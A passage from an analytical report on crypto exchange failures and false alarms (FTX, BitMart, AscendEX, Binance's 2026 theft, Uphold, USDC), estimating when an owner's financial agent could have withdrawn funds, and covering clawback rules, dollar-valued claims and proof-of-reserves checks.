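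On 6 November Changpeng Zhao, then the head of Binance, announced that the company would sell its FTT, worth more than $500 million. The next day Bankman-Fried wrote that FTX was fine and had enough to cover all client holdings. Customers withdrew about $6 billion in three days. On the morning of 8 November FTX stopped processing withdrawals, and FTT fell below $5, from $22 the day before. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

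Customers had six days to withdraw after the leak, and less than two after Zhao's announcement. Withdrawing cost little more than a fee. At the 0.67 percent exit threshold from the earlier example, the leak alone justified leaving. An owner who took a weekend to decide could have missed the chance.

Former executives testified in 2023 that FTX's software exempted Alameda from the forced sales that other customers faced and let its account go deep into the negative. Alameda had used these privileges, and customer money paid into bank accounts it controlled, to take about $8 billion. The privileges were written into FTX's code, so customers could not have discovered them from prices, reserve figures or status pages.

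In the following weeks, investors bought FTX customers' claims for around 10 cents on the dollar. An agent estimating L from those prices would have put it at about 90 percent. That estimate would have been far too high, because the estate recovered more than expected, partly from investments that had risen in value, including a stake in the AI company Anthropic.

Larger customers of the international exchange waited two and a half years for their first payment. After the third round of distributions, on 30 September 2025, they had received 78 percent of their claims, according to Blockworks. A fourth round in March 2026 brought them to 96 percent, according to the FTX Recovery Trust (2026). Customers of the American exchange had received 100 percent by then. A fifth round that began on 31 July brought both groups to 105 percent (AskFuzz, 2026). The amount above 100 percent is interest, which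 the plan allowed at up to 9 percent a year.

To be paid, customers had to prove their identity, supply tax documents and register with one of three approved payment companies. Those who had not registered within six months of the fifth round risked losing their recoveries. The liquidators of FTX Digital Markets, FTX's Bahamian company, imposed similar conditions in their *Notice of Distribution Record Date for the next Distribution* (2026). An agent could track such deadlines for years, but the owner would have to pass the identity checks.

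### Two failures in the summer of 2026

The exchange AscendEX gave its customers almost no warning. On 2 July 2026 ZachXBT, a pseudonymous blockchain investigator, reported that the exchange had processed no withdrawals for nine days while still accepting deposits. According to ThreatCluster's *AscendEX Faces Ongoing Withdrawal Issues; Users Advised to Report to Authorities*, he also found that its hot wallets, the internet-connected wallets an exchange uses for payouts, lacked reserves of major coins such as ether. One customer, whose market-making funds were stuck there, wrote in the forum thread *Ascendex cessation of operations and blocking user withdrawals* (2026) that the exchange's software connection first showed faults on 29 June.

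AscendEX told customers on 6 July that it had ceased operations on 1 July. It cited regulatory pressure and financial difficulties and gave no assurance that everyone could withdraw in full (The Block, *AscendEX crypto exchange shuts down, no assurance on user payouts*, 2026). From the same day it reviewed every withdrawal by hand (The Defiant, *AscendEX Halts Operations, Freezes Automated Withdrawals*, 2026). For existing customers, the first clear sign of trouble was the withdrawal freeze itself. But an agent that noticed a late payout could still have cancelled a scheduled deposit, keeping new money out during the days when AscendEX accepted deposits and paid nothing.

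BitMart's customers had longer, though it is unclear how much longer. By May 2026 people were complaining online that they could not withdraw. On 23 May the exchange replied that its risk system had intercepted 239 linked accounts, which it accused of exploiting its promotions, and that everything was running normally. It promised to publish a proof-of-reserves report once it had dealt with security considerations. In June it announced an Australian licence. In a report on the first half of the year, its global chief executive, Nathan Chow, wrote that BitMart was eight years old and intended to be there for the next eight. On the evening of 25 July, American time, BitMart published a notice that it would close. The Block's *BitMart to wind down trading platform* (2026) reports the notice alongside these earlier statements.

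Chow had learned the day before that he was losing his job, and he said nobody had consulted him about the closure. In the notice, BitMart told customers that withdrawals remained available and recommended submitting requests by 26 August. Its own token fell almost 60 percent in a day. Zhao, the Binance co-founder, thought the process looked like an orderly wind-down.

*BitMart suggests restructuring weeks after closure announcement* (Lyon, 2026) reports that customers spent weeks trying and failing to withdraw all their assets. The chief product officer resigned. In August, BitMart's own Chinese-language X account carried a post, written in the name of users and employees, demanding that the founder, Sheldon Xia, account for customers' money and say when management had first known that the platform could not process withdrawals normally. Xia called the claims "fabricated rumors", as Unchained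 reported. Chow had advised customers to rely only on the exchange's official channels, and within weeks the founder was disputing a post on one of them. An agent that ranks official statements above other sources would have had no way to choose between the post and Xia's denial.

Over the weekend of 22 August BitMart proposed a restructuring instead of a closure. According to Unchained, the investment firm Echo Base announced on 2 September that it had organised a committee of customers and was considering whether they could force the exchange into insolvency proceedings. By late November BitMart had disclosed a shortfall of $319.5 million and only $1.9 million in liquid assets to repay customers. Whale Alert's *Bitmart faces collapse after disclosing a $319.5 million shortfall* (2026) lists high-yield promotions, falling revenue and abuse of BitMart's rebates among the causes of the shortfall.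 One group of 74 creditors had about $34 million at stake, roughly 18 times the exchange's liquid assets.

Nine weeks passed between BitMart's denial and its closure notice. The August letter asked Xia whether an ordinary customer could have withdrawn a full balance in that time. An agent could have spotted one sign without inside knowledge. Two months after BitMart promised a full reserves report, The Block found none on the exchange's website. A missing report is weak evidence by itself, since companies often miss deadlines. It is stronger evidence when customers are already complaining about withdrawals and the company has chosen the report as its way to answer them.

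Older thefts may also have mattered. In December 2021 thieves took $196 million from BitMart, and Xia promised to compensate users from the company's own funds (CoinDesk, *BitMart CEO Says Stolen Private Key Behind $196M Hack*, 2021). AscendEX lost about $78 million to hackers the same month. If either company never fully replaced what it lost, it could have operated with the shortfall for more than four years while still meeting daily withdrawals. Customers had no audited accounts in which to check for one.

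### How much time there was

| Platform | First usable sign | Payouts stopped | Time to leave | What customers got back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MF Global | Downgrade, 24 October 2011 | 31 October 2011 | 7 days | 100%, by 2014 |
| Mt. Gox | Dollar payouts suspended, 20 June 2013 | 7 February 2014, for bitcoin | 232 days | About 19% of the coins, from July 2024 |
| Celsius | TerraUSD collapse, early May 2022 | 12 June 2022 | About 5 weeks | 64.9% of filing-date value by August 2025, plus shares |
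| FTX | Leaked balance sheet, 2 November 2022 | 8 November 2022 | 6 days | 105% of filing-date value by July 2026 |
| AscendEX | Unpaid withdrawals, late June 2026 | Late June 2026 | None | Unknown |
| BitMart | Complaints and denial, 23 May 2026 | Unclear; widespread failures from late July 2026 | At most about 9 weeks | Still in dispute in November 2026 |

In most of these cases, an agent had time to ask its owner. Even at FTX, an owner could have taken three days to answer a message sent on 2 November and still had time to withdraw. But an agent that waited for stronger evidence before asking would have used up most of that time. After Zhao's announcement, customers withdrew $6 billion, and every hour of delay put more of them ahead of the owner.

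The type of asset mattered as well as the date. At Mt. Gox, dollar withdrawals were delayed for months while customers could still withdraw bitcoin freely. An agent tracking only its own dollar payouts would have concluded that it couldn't get its money out, while one tracking only bitcoin transfers would have seen nothing wrong before February. Comparing the two gave the best information, and the gap between bitcoin's price at Mt. Gox and on other exchanges measured the difference continuously.

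A platform's reassurances were almost useless for judging whether it was in trouble, because a sound exchange would have said the same. Celsius, FTX and BitMart all told customers that things were fine, Celsius and FTX within days of the freeze. An agent should probably give such statements no weight unless they contain something it can check, like a named bank or a date for a report.

### When the estate asks for the money back

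Clawback may force an owner to return money that the agent got out in time. Its purpose is to make creditors share a loss instead of letting those who asked first escape it. Section 547 of the US Bankruptcy Code calls a recoverable payment a preference. To recover one, the estate (the pool of assets that a court shares among creditors) must establish five things:

1. The company transferred its own property to a creditor. If the coins had always belonged to the customer, returning them would not count, which is one reason why the ruling that Celsius owned the Earn coins mattered so much.
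2. It was paying a debt that already existed. A customer's balance is usually such a debt.
3. It was insolvent at the time. The law presumes this for the last 90 days, though the customer may try to disprove it.
4. It paid within 90 days before the filing, or within a year if the creditor was an insider such as a director.
5. The creditor received more than it would have received in a liquidation. This is nearly always true of a full withdrawal from a company that cannot repay everyone.

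The list does not include what the customer knew, so someone who withdrew after reading about Alameda's balance sheet is in the same position as someone who withdrew the same day to pay for a car.

Customers' main defence protects payments made in the ordinary course of business. A $3,000 payout that an agent has requested every Friday for two years looks ordinary, while a sudden withdrawal of the whole balance does not. Another gives credit for new value, meaning money the customer put in after the withdrawal. If an agent withdraws $50,000, decides the alarm was false and sends $20,000 back, the owner's exposure falls to $30,000. A third protects small sums. When Celsius and FTX filed for bankruptcy, their estates could not recover payments to one creditor that totalled less than $7,575. The limit is $8,575 for filings since April 2025.

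The most disputed defence is a safe harbour in section 546(e) for certain payments under securities contracts that involve financial institutions. Congress wrote it to stop one bankruptcy from unwinding trades across the market. Many former Celsius customers have raised it, and a great deal of money depends on whether a crypto platform's terms of use are a securities contract and whether the platform or its customers are the kind of institution the section covers.

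A customer who returns a payment gets a claim for the same amount. Suppose the owner's agent withdraws $50,000 from an exchange that later pays its creditors 60 cents on the dollar. If the estate recovers the full $50,000, the owner gets a claim for that amount and eventually receives $30,000, the same as if the agent had never acted. Even a fully successful clawback therefore leaves the owner no worse off than staying, apart from legal costs, so the risk of one is rarely a reason to stay.

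In practice, estates settle, because suing tens of thousands of people costs more than most of them owe. Under the Celsius plan, customers who had withdrawn no more than $100,000 net in the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing were generally safe from claims. Those who had withdrawn more could settle by paying 27.5 percent of the net amount. In July 2024 the estate began suing more than two thousand former customers who had not settled.

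FTX's estate was more lenient. The settlement terms it announced in October 2023 covered only withdrawals made in the last nine days before the filing, starting on the day of the Alameda leak. Customers could settle for 15 percent of what they had withdrawn in those days, and the estate asked for nothing if that 15 percent came to less than $250,000. It kept the right to exclude insiders and anyone who had known about the misuse of customer money.

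An owner with $50,000 at either platform would therefore have kept everything the agent withdrew. For larger accounts at Celsius, leaving helped much less than it seemed to at the time. Ignoring price changes, a customer who withdrew $200,000 in May 2022 and later settled paid back $55,000 and kept $145,000, or 72.5 percent. A customer who stayed had received 64.9 percent by August 2025, or nearly 80 percent if the mining shares were worth what the plan assumed. At that value, the customer who left recovered slightly less, but had the use of the money from 2022 and did not depend on the price of unlisted shares.

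The 90 days are counted back from the bankruptcy filing, not from the freeze, so a longer gap between the two leaves fewer days of withdrawals open to recovery. FTX filed three days after it stopped paying, so its estate could seek to recover almost three months of withdrawals. Celsius filed 31 days after its freeze, so its estate could reach only the last 59 days of withdrawals before the freeze. If BitMart's customers force it into an American bankruptcy late enough, everyone who got money out in July 2026 will be outside the period. But Echo Base had not named the company or the country it would choose, and other countries have their own rules on recovering such payments.

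### Full repayment at old prices

By July 2026, a former FTX customer who held one bitcoin had received 105 percent of their claim but was still far worse off than if they had withdrawn the coin. Section 502(b) of the Bankruptcy Code requires the court to value claims in dollars as of the filing date. FTX filed near the bottom of the market, and the court valued a bitcoin at $16,871.63, so the customer received about $17,700. That buys about 0.3 of a bitcoin at roughly $60,000, the price displayed alongside Basis Desk's *Crypto Bankruptcies* (2026) on 27 November 2026. Some creditors therefore still call the recoveries insufficient, as BingX's *FTX Recovery Trust plans $2.2B fourth creditor payout on March 31, 2026* (2026) notes, even though the estate has paid more than the dollar value of the claims.

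The loss therefore depended on what the customer would have held otherwise. Someone with dollars at FTX lost mainly because repayment was delayed. If they could have earned 5 percent a year elsewhere, the payments up to July 2026 were worth about 92 percent of the balance on the filing date, a loss of about 8 percent. Someone who would have kept their bitcoin lost about 70 percent of it. With a withdrawal fee of 0.4 percent, the exit threshold is about 5 percent for the dollar holder and 0.6 percent for the bitcoin holder. An agent needs to know whether its owner measures the account in coins or dollars before it can choose a value for L.

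Celsius's bankruptcy plan valued customers' claims at July 2022 prices, with bitcoin at $19,881, but paid them largely in coins valued at January 2024 prices, when bitcoin was worth about $43,000. In the first round, a customer who had held one bitcoin received about 58 percent of $19,881, or about $11,500, which was worth just over a quarter of a bitcoin by then.

Mt. Gox's bankruptcy in Japan fixed claims at about $483 per bitcoin. When the price soared in 2017, the coins still in the estate became worth more than all the claims combined. If the case had continued as a liquidation, customers would have received their $483 per bitcoin, and much of the rest could have gone to the company's shareholders, chiefly Karpelès. In June 2018 a Tokyo court moved the case to civil rehabilitation, which allowed customers to receive coins. A customer who had lost one bitcoin and got back 0.19 bitcoin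 in July 2024 received coins worth about $10,600, or 22 times the original claim.

A customer whose bitcoin was locked in at Mt. Gox ended up with more dollars than one who withdrew in January 2014 and sold. This was luck, and it gives an agent no reason to stay at a weak exchange. An agent that withdrew the bitcoin and kept it would have had five times as much as the locked-in customer.

Fixing claims in dollars can also favour customers. If coins fall in price after the conversion date, a dollar claim is worth more than the coins, provided the estate can pay it. The 74 BitMart creditors are nevertheless contesting a proposal to convert their claims to dollars. The choice matters most for small tokens, since a platform's collapse can depress the price of tokens that trade mainly there.

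### What six failures cannot tell an agent

Investigators, courts and journalists pieced together what happened at the platforms described here because every one of them failed. Their work shows how often failing platforms had late payouts or strange prices beforehand. But an agent needs to know how likely a platform with late payouts is to be failing, which depends on how many sound platforms also pay late.

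Suppose that 10 platforms in 1,000 fail in a year and all 10 pay late before they fail. If 50 of the other 990 also pay late, a platform that pays late has about a 17 percent chance of failing. If 500 of them do, the chance is about 2 percent. An owner whose exit threshold is 8.3 percent should leave in the first case and stay in the second. The histories of Mt. Gox and BitMart are equally consistent with both cases.

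The dates in the table have a related weakness, because they were chosen with hindsight. The leak of 2 November is easy to pick as the first usable sign at FTX when one knows what happened on the 8th. Customers at the time were reading dozens of alarming stories about other exchanges, most of which continued to pay out. Bitstamp suspended bitcoin withdrawals in the same week of February 2014 that Mt. Gox blamed transaction malleability. It gave the same reason as Mt. Gox, but reopened within days.

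## Alarms at platforms that survived

Bitstamp was one of many platforms that stopped payouts and later resumed them. Since then, much larger companies have lost money to thieves, frozen withdrawals or traded at unusual prices, and their customers still got their money. These cases show an agent what a false alarm looks like from outside and what it costs to act on one.

### The theft at Binance

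Shortly after 20:00 UTC on 29 October 2026, thieves began emptying the wallets that Binance used to process transactions. They took most of the $6.3 billion in about 20 minutes, according to The Straits Times' *Gone in 20 minutes, how the biggest heist in crypto history unfolded* (2026). The transfers appeared on public blockchains, so an agent watching those wallets could have seen the money leave. But exchanges also move large sums between their own wallets, so the agent could not have been sure that this was a theft. *Binance Pauses Withdrawals Amid Potential Security Investigation* (Brooks, 2026) reported that two and a half hours later, Binance had paused withdrawals and accounts still conflicted on whether there had been a hack.

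That evening the co-founder Yi He wrote that "User funds are safe" and that Binance would cover all the losses (Sabin, 2026, *Binance halts trading after biggest-ever crypto hack*). Outsiders' guesses at the loss ranged from $2 billion to $8 billion until Binance estimated it at about $6.3 billion (Roberts, 2026, *The $6.3 billion Binance hack*). Customers could compare that figure with Binance's emergency fund, a $1 billion reserve of bitcoin. The other $5.3 billion would have to come from the company's own resources, and customers could not see how large those were.

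On Friday, Binance said it had found more points of breach and dropped its first explanation, that the thieves had got in through one engineer's laptop. By then, the companies that issue stablecoins (coins designed to stay worth one dollar) had frozen about half of the stolen assets. This stopped the thieves from using those coins but did not return them to Binance, and the analytics firm TRM Labs thought $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether was beyond reach. Bitcoin and ether had fallen only about 3 percent, which Roberts took as a sign that the market expected Binance to absorb the loss. That is weak evidence, because bitcoin held elsewhere keeps its value if Binance fails.

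On Saturday Binance (2026) announced that it had replaced 90 percent of the stolen assets, using parts of the emergency fund and of an insurance fund for its futures business, along with its corporate treasury. It published the emergency fund's blockchain address, so anyone could watch that balance. It listed ten coins, including bitcoin, ether and the main stablecoins, for which it now held everything it owed. The missing 10 percent was in less traded tokens that were hard to buy in bulk. Binance also published a snapshot of its reserves and promised the full cryptographic proof by Tuesday 3 November. Customers still could not see what remained in the treasury or whether the company had borrowed to fill the gap.

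Binance reopened withdrawals on Sunday 1 November, more than two days after the freeze, starting with bitcoin (Digital Journal's *Binance says resuming withdrawals after major hack* (2026)). On Monday it restored dollar withdrawals and finished the reserves proof a day before its deadline (NewsBTC's *Binance Publishes New Proof-of-Reserves Snapshot Following October Attack* (2026)). By Tuesday customers had withdrawn a net $4.72 billion, mostly in the stablecoin USDT, or about 3 percent of the assets on the platform. They had also deposited $2.7 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Binance clients pull $6b after hack as crypto world studies fallout* (2026).

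Some assets stayed locked for much longer. Around 9 November, Binance reopened withdrawals of its Alpha tokens, a group of newer and riskier coins, on four networks, while other assets remained restricted (Brooks, 2026, *Binance Restores Alpha Withdrawals on Four Networks*). By 14 November, 87 networks were open, and the company aimed to open the rest by the end of the following week (Thompson, 2026, *Binance Reopens Withdrawals on 87 Networks, Targets Full Recovery*). It apparently finished several days late, since the news that it had lifted the freeze and completed its recovery came on 27 November (Cabral, 2026, *Binance lifts crypto withdrawal freeze as '$6.3bn theft recovery complete'*).

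Bitcoin owners therefore waited less than three days, but the owner of an obscure token may have waited four weeks. An agent could perhaps have shortened the longer wait. Sabin reported that Binance had halted trading, but Yi He's post mentioned only deposits and withdrawals. If trading was open on 1 November, an agent could have sold a locked token for bitcoin and withdrawn the bitcoin, much as Mt. Gox customers did with their dollars.

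Binance repaid its users, but by 3 December its emergency fund was down to about $500 million (Brooks, 2026, *Binance Repays Users After $6.3B Hack, but SAFU Is Half Full*), so customers have less visible protection against another theft.

### What an agent could have done about it

An agent had almost no time to withdraw its user's money before the freeze. Binance later traced the attack to June, when an engineer installed a tampered program, according to AiSeek's *Binance says about $6.3 billion was stolen in the largest crypto hack* (2026), an automated news summary. So attackers were active inside the exchange for more than four months while it paid customers normally.

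Once withdrawals reopened, the agent had a choice, and it could have roughly estimated L, the loss given failure. If $4.72 billion was 3 percent of the assets on the platform, the total was roughly $157 billion and the thieves had taken about 4 percent of it. If the rest of the assets were really there, Binance could have paid customers about 96 cents on the dollar even with no money of its own. With L at 4 percent and a withdrawal fee of 0.4 percent, the exit threshold is 10 percent. An agent that doubted that those assets existed should have used a much larger L. With L at 60 percent, the threshold falls to 0.67 percent, and withdrawing the idle coins was the better choice.

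Those who withdrew on 1 November turned out not to need to, but they lost little by doing so. For the $50,000 account, withdrawing would have cost $200 and caused some inconvenience.

Borrowed positions were a bigger problem. A 3 percent fall in bitcoin would have cost the owner in our example $900 of the $10,000 stake, far too little to trigger a forced sale. A customer who had borrowed ten times their stake would have been close to a forced sale, and their agent could not have added collateral while Binance refused deposits. Across the crypto market, brokers and exchanges closed more than $1.3 billion of borrowed positions, according to a TRM Labs executive quoted by AsiaOne. A customer can lose money in a freeze even if the platform later pays everyone in full.

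### Slow payouts at Uphold

Three days after Binance reopened, customers of Uphold, a smaller exchange, began to face withdrawal delays. Uphold blamed a disruption at an outside transaction-monitoring company, which it would not name. On 5 November it said about 80 percent of crypto deposits and withdrawals were going through. On 9 November it said more transactions needed review and repeated that funds were safe. Customers reported delays of a few hours to four days, and some people on social media claimed there was a bank run. On 10 November Uphold's chief product officer wrote that most transactions had cleared and he didn't expect more "massive delays". *Ripple-linked Uphold faces withdrawal delays amid ‘bank run’ claims* (Wise, 2026) sets out this timeline.

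Uphold did not name its supplier, but an agent could have partly checked the explanation, because a supplier's breakdown should have caused trouble for its other clients at about the same time. Chainalysis, a company that screens crypto addresses for links to crime, had announced an outage of its screening service on the morning of 4 November, New York time. On 5 November the Japanese exchange Coincheck suspended crypto transfers and blamed an outage elsewhere. Wise calls the overlap with Chainalysis a coincidence and not proof. The overlap still makes the innocent explanation more likely, since a cash shortage at Uphold would not have stopped transfers at Coincheck. Uphold also said that the fault affected a service called Topper, but this is weaker support because Uphold owns Topper.

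An agent that judged Uphold by its recent news would have been more worried. The company had laid off staff. In April it had agreed to pay more than $5 million to settle claims by New York's attorney general that it misled customers about CredEarn, an investment product. Uphold's users lost over $34 million when the company behind CredEarn collapsed. In July Uphold paused deposits for European customers while it applied for a licence. All of this is compatible with a solvent company that has legal and supplier problems.

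The 80 percent figure is also hard to interpret, because a company that is short of cash can pay most requests by paying the small ones first. Knowing which withdrawals were delayed would help. A screening fault would probably delay transfers to unfamiliar addresses, whatever their size, while a cash shortage would mostly delay large ones. A single customer's agent can't see other customers' withdrawals, but a company that runs agents for thousands of customers could compare their withdrawals.

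Based on the earlier figures, an agent with idle coins at Uphold should have requested a withdrawal on 4 November if it thought the chance of failure was even 1 percent. Its request would have joined the same queue as everyone else's, and at worst the owner would have paid an unnecessary fee.

Uphold's conduct up to 10 November is consistent with a fault at a supplier. This report counts it as a survivor only provisionally, because BitMart announced its closure nine weeks after denying that it had a problem.

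### Selling a digital dollar for 87 cents

In March 2023 a false alarm cost some customers far more than a fee. The American company Circle issues USDC, a stablecoin. It promises to redeem each coin for a dollar and backs that promise with cash and short-term government debt. On Friday 10 March regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank. Late that night Circle disclosed that $3.3 billion of its roughly $40 billion in reserves was on deposit there.

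Circle could redeem coins only when banks were open, and Coinbase suspended its own exchange of USDC for dollars until Monday. The quickest way to get dollars was to sell USDC to someone else, and on Saturday the price fell to about 87 cents. Circle promised to cover any shortfall from its own resources. On Sunday evening the US government guaranteed all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank, and by Monday USDC was trading close to a dollar again.

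An owner whose agent sold 50,000 USDC at 87 cents lost $6,500, while an owner whose agent was offline that weekend lost nothing.

Selling at that price was hard to justify even on what Circle had disclosed by Saturday. If Circle had lost the whole $3.3 billion and replaced none of it, the remaining reserves would have covered about 92 cents per coin. Holding would have lost about 8 percent, while selling cost 13 percent. The exit threshold, c / L, was therefore above 100 percent, so even an agent certain that the deposit was gone should have held.

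This calculation leaves out the run, which would have pushed more of the loss onto customers who kept their coins. Customers withdrew about $7 billion from USDC over the week after the bank's collapse, according to AsiaOne. If they had all received a dollar per coin while the $3.3 billion was missing, each remaining coin would have been worth about 90 cents. For that value to fall to 87 cents, customers would have had to redeem more than $14 billion at full price.

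A seller at 87 cents might still have been right to fear losses that Circle had not disclosed. Other banks were in trouble that weekend, and regulators closed a second one, Signature Bank, on Sunday. If an agent feared that USDC would become worthless, so that L was 100 percent, its exit threshold was 13 percent. Most of Circle's reserves were in short-term government debt, so it is hard to see what evidence could have justified a probability that high.

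Uphold's customers could leave for a fee, while USDC holders had to sell at a discount to buyers who knew the sellers were frightened. An agent can afford many false alarms like the one at Uphold, because each costs only a fee. It needs much stronger evidence before selling at a discount, especially at a weekend, when the discount may last only until the banks open.

Strange prices can also come from an exchange's own systems. During a market crash on 10 October 2025, many coins appeared to trade on Binance far below prices elsewhere. Binance acknowledged "technical issues" and paid affected users about $283 million, as Bloomberg Government's *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff* (2025) reports. Two days later it offered $300 million more to customers whose positions it had forcibly closed. An agent that chose to sell at those prices might not have qualified for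 that money.

### Bybit and the earlier scares at Binance

In February 2025 hackers linked to North Korea stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. This was about 9 percent of the roughly $17 billion Bybit held, more than twice the share that thieves later took from Binance. Bybit kept withdrawals open, and customers took out more than $4 billion within about a day. It replaced the stolen coins within three days by borrowing and by buying on the market. In November 2026 Bybit was still operating and received some of the money that left other exchanges.

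Binance went through a run in December 2022, a month after FTX collapsed, and processed net outflows of about $6 billion in 72 hours. On 13 December it stopped paying out USDC for several hours. Changpeng Zhao, then its chief executive, said Binance had to convert another stablecoin into USDC through a New York bank that had not opened yet. An agent could have checked whether it was still before banking hours in New York. It could also have withdrawn a different stablecoin, since Binance was still paying out others.

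In May 2023 Binance halted bitcoin withdrawals twice in 12 hours and blamed a backlog of pending transactions, according to Forkast's *Binance resumes Bitcoin withdrawals after halting transactions twice in 12 hours*. The queue of unconfirmed payments on the bitcoin network is public, and it was unusually long that weekend. Withdrawals resumed on the Monday.

An earlier theft, in May 2019, led to a longer suspension. Hackers took 7,000 bitcoin from a wallet that held about 2 percent of Binance's bitcoin, and the exchange suspended deposits and withdrawals for about a week (RTTNews). Zhao said he aimed to reopen the following Tuesday (Sengezer, 2019, *Binance to resume deposits and withdrawals on Tuesday*), and withdrawals returned that week.

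### Could an agent have told the difference?

An agent can infer little from a withdrawal freeze alone. Celsius stopped withdrawals and failed, Binance stopped them and recovered, and Bybit never stopped them. The table compares four other signs that might distinguish platforms that fail from those that survive.

| Platform | Cause that outsiders could check | Reopening date | New money that outsiders could see | What still worked |
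|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mt. Gox, 2014 (failed) | Yes, a real software flaw | None | None | Trading |
| Celsius, 2022 (failed) | No | None | None | No withdrawals |
| FTX, 2022 (failed) | No | None | None | Almost no withdrawals |
| BitMart, 2026 (failed) | No | None | None | Some withdrawals |
| Bybit, 2025 | Yes, a theft | Never closed | Yes, replacement coins | All withdrawals |
| Binance, 2026 | Yes, a theft | Early steps on time, last one late | Part of it | Bitcoin after two days, others in stages |
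| Uphold, 2026 | Partly; supplier not named | None | None | About 80% of transfers |
| Circle (USDC), 2023 | Yes, a named bank and sum | Monday, kept | Government guarantee | Sales to other holders |

A platform can explain its trouble truthfully and still be insolvent, so an explanation is more useful if it also puts a limit on the loss. Binance and Circle each gave a figure that customers could compare with total assets, which came to 4 percent at Binance and 8 percent at Circle. The technical flaw that Mt. Gox blamed on 10 February 2014 was real, but the company didn't say how many coins were missing.

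Promised dates are easy to check, but meeting one doesn't guarantee that customers get paid. Mt. Gox also announced the return of dollar withdrawals on schedule, and many customers still waited months for their money. An agent should therefore count a promise as kept only when payments arrive, preferably other people's as well as its own.

Visible new money is probably the strongest of these signs, because a company that has run out of money cannot easily produce it. But promises of money can look much the same at first. After its 2021 theft, BitMart promised to compensate users from company funds, as Binance did in 2026. Binance agreed in principle to rescue FTX on the day FTX stopped withdrawals, then pulled out a day later. In 2026, Binance customers could watch coins leave the emergency fund, but the fund held $1 billion, less than a sixth of the loss, and most of the replacement money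 came from sources they could not inspect.

A platform that still pays out some coins may be solvent or insolvent, as the bitcoin payouts at Mt. Gox showed, but an agent can use whatever services still work. When Binance reopened bitcoin withdrawals, an agent with bitcoin there could have withdrawn it for a small fee instead of guessing whether the exchange would recover.

The strongest evidence usually came too late for the hardest decision. On the night of 29 October, an agent knew of a theft of unknown size and a promise to cover it. The list of covered coins came two days later, and the proof of reserves two days after that, when customers could already withdraw bitcoin. At Uphold, where most payments were still going through, an agent had to decide on 4 November knowing little more than that an unnamed supplier was involved.

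### Survival depended on customers too

The withdrawals from Binance in December 2022 were about as large and as fast as those that exposed FTX a month earlier, but Binance, unlike FTX, had the money to pay its customers. The size of a run therefore shows how much ready money a platform needs, but not whether the platform is solvent.

In 2026 the small outflow helped Binance. It was still buying the less traded tokens when it reopened, and heavy withdrawals of those tokens could have forced it to pay more for them or keep them locked for longer. The freeze also gave it two days to replace the main coins before anyone could withdraw. In Diamond and Dybvig's theory, a suspension should work this way when the bank's assets are good. Kevin March, co-founder of a crypto trading firm, told Sabin that the same theft would have been "catastrophic" for any other crypto business. Bybit's recovery from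 a proportionally larger loss suggests that size was not the only factor.

Some customers may have stayed calm because they had already moved most of their money out, rather than because they trusted Binance. Ryan Tan, a customer who was in no hurry to withdraw, told Reuters that he had kept little money in his Binance account since FTX collapsed. If agents with low exit thresholds had managed a large share of the accounts, many more withdrawal requests might have arrived on the Sunday morning.

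With so few cases, it is easy to find a rule that fits. For example, an agent could stay whenever a platform discloses a loss of less than 10 percent of its assets and promises to cover it. That would have worked at Binance, Bybit and Circle, but the 10 percent threshold is easy to pick after seeing how those cases ended. The survivors are also less varied than they look, because five of the episodes happened at Binance, which had grown large and profitable enough to pay for its mistakes.

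## What an outsider can check about a platform's solvency

Binance published a new proof of its reserves after the October 2026 theft, but solvency depends on debts as well as reserves. Outsiders usually see only some of a platform's assets and the debts it chooses to publish. An exchange may be safer than it looks because it has money in bank accounts that outsiders can't trace, or weaker because it has a loan it has never disclosed.

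### Accounts, filings, wallets and prices

Audited accounts are the best source because an auditor can ask for bank confirmations and loan contracts, and so can examine debts as well as assets. Many platforms don't have audited accounts. The Trusted Professional, a publication of New York's accountants' society, notes that a privately held company does not need a full audit.

Accounts also go out of date. KPMG signed a clean opinion on Silicon Valley Bank's accounts on 24 February 2023, two weeks before regulators closed the bank. But a careful reader could have found the problem in the notes to those accounts, which gave a market value of $76.2 billion for bonds that the balance sheet carried at $91.3 billion. The $15.1 billion difference was nearly as large as the bank's equity (its assets minus its debts), which was $16 billion on the balance sheet. An agent can catch this kind of weakness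 by reading the notes and recalculating equity with the bonds at market value.

The wording of a company's filings can also help predict bankruptcy. *Bankruptcy Prediction from 10-K Narratives* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) scored 40,475 American annual reports for language about distress, such as trouble refinancing a loan. In 128 cases, the company went bankrupt within a year. The study measured prediction by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen failing company as riskier than a randomly chosen surviving one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. A model using five accounting figures had an AUC of 0.83, and adding the language score raised it to 0.90. With the language score, the tenth of companies ranked riskiest included 65 percent of the bankruptcies, up from 44 percent. An outsider can use this method only on platforms that file such reports.

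Public blockchains are the most current source. An agent that knows which wallets belong to an exchange can read their balances at any moment, but a falling balance is hard to interpret. Suppose an exchange owes customers $1 billion and its wallets fall from $1.02 billion to $840 million in a week. If customers withdrew the $180 million, its debts fell by the same amount and it still has its $20 million surplus. If a thief took the money, the exchange is $160 million short. Thousands of small transfers to different addresses suggest customer withdrawals, while one large transfer could be a theft, a loan or a move to another of the exchange's own wallets.

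Market prices reflect the judgement of people with money at stake. If a company's bonds yield 6 percentage points a year more than safe government bonds, and investors expect to lose 60 percent in a default, the price implies a default risk of about 6 / 60, or 10 percent a year. The true risk is probably lower, because investors also want to be paid for bearing it. Prices can move well before official ratings. *Predicting Credit Spreads and Ratings with Machine Learning* (2025) describes two bonds of the Chinese property developer Vanke, whose extra yield had risen sharply by early October 2023. Fitch downgraded them on 17 October and Moody's on 24 November, while S&P and nine Chinese agencies did not change their ratings all year.

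That is a single case, and few crypto exchanges have bonds that trade on a market. Many have their own token, but its price is a poor substitute for a bond price, since a platform can support it with customers' money, as Celsius did.

### Proof of reserves, step by step

In a proof of reserves, a platform tries to show what it holds at one moment and, in fuller versions, what it owes. *Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities* (2026) describes the usual result as a statement that some percentage of deposits is fully backed.

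The exchange starts with its debts to customers. According to the trading firm Jump Crypto (2022), it can give an outside auditor an anonymised list of balances or publish the balances as an anonymised tree. The tree is usually a Merkle sum tree. Suppose an exchange has four customers who own 100 coins between them.

| Level | Entries |
|---|---|
| Customers | Alice 10, Bob 25, Carol 5, Dan 60 |
| Pairs | Alice and Bob 35, Carol and Dan 65 |
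| Root | 100 |

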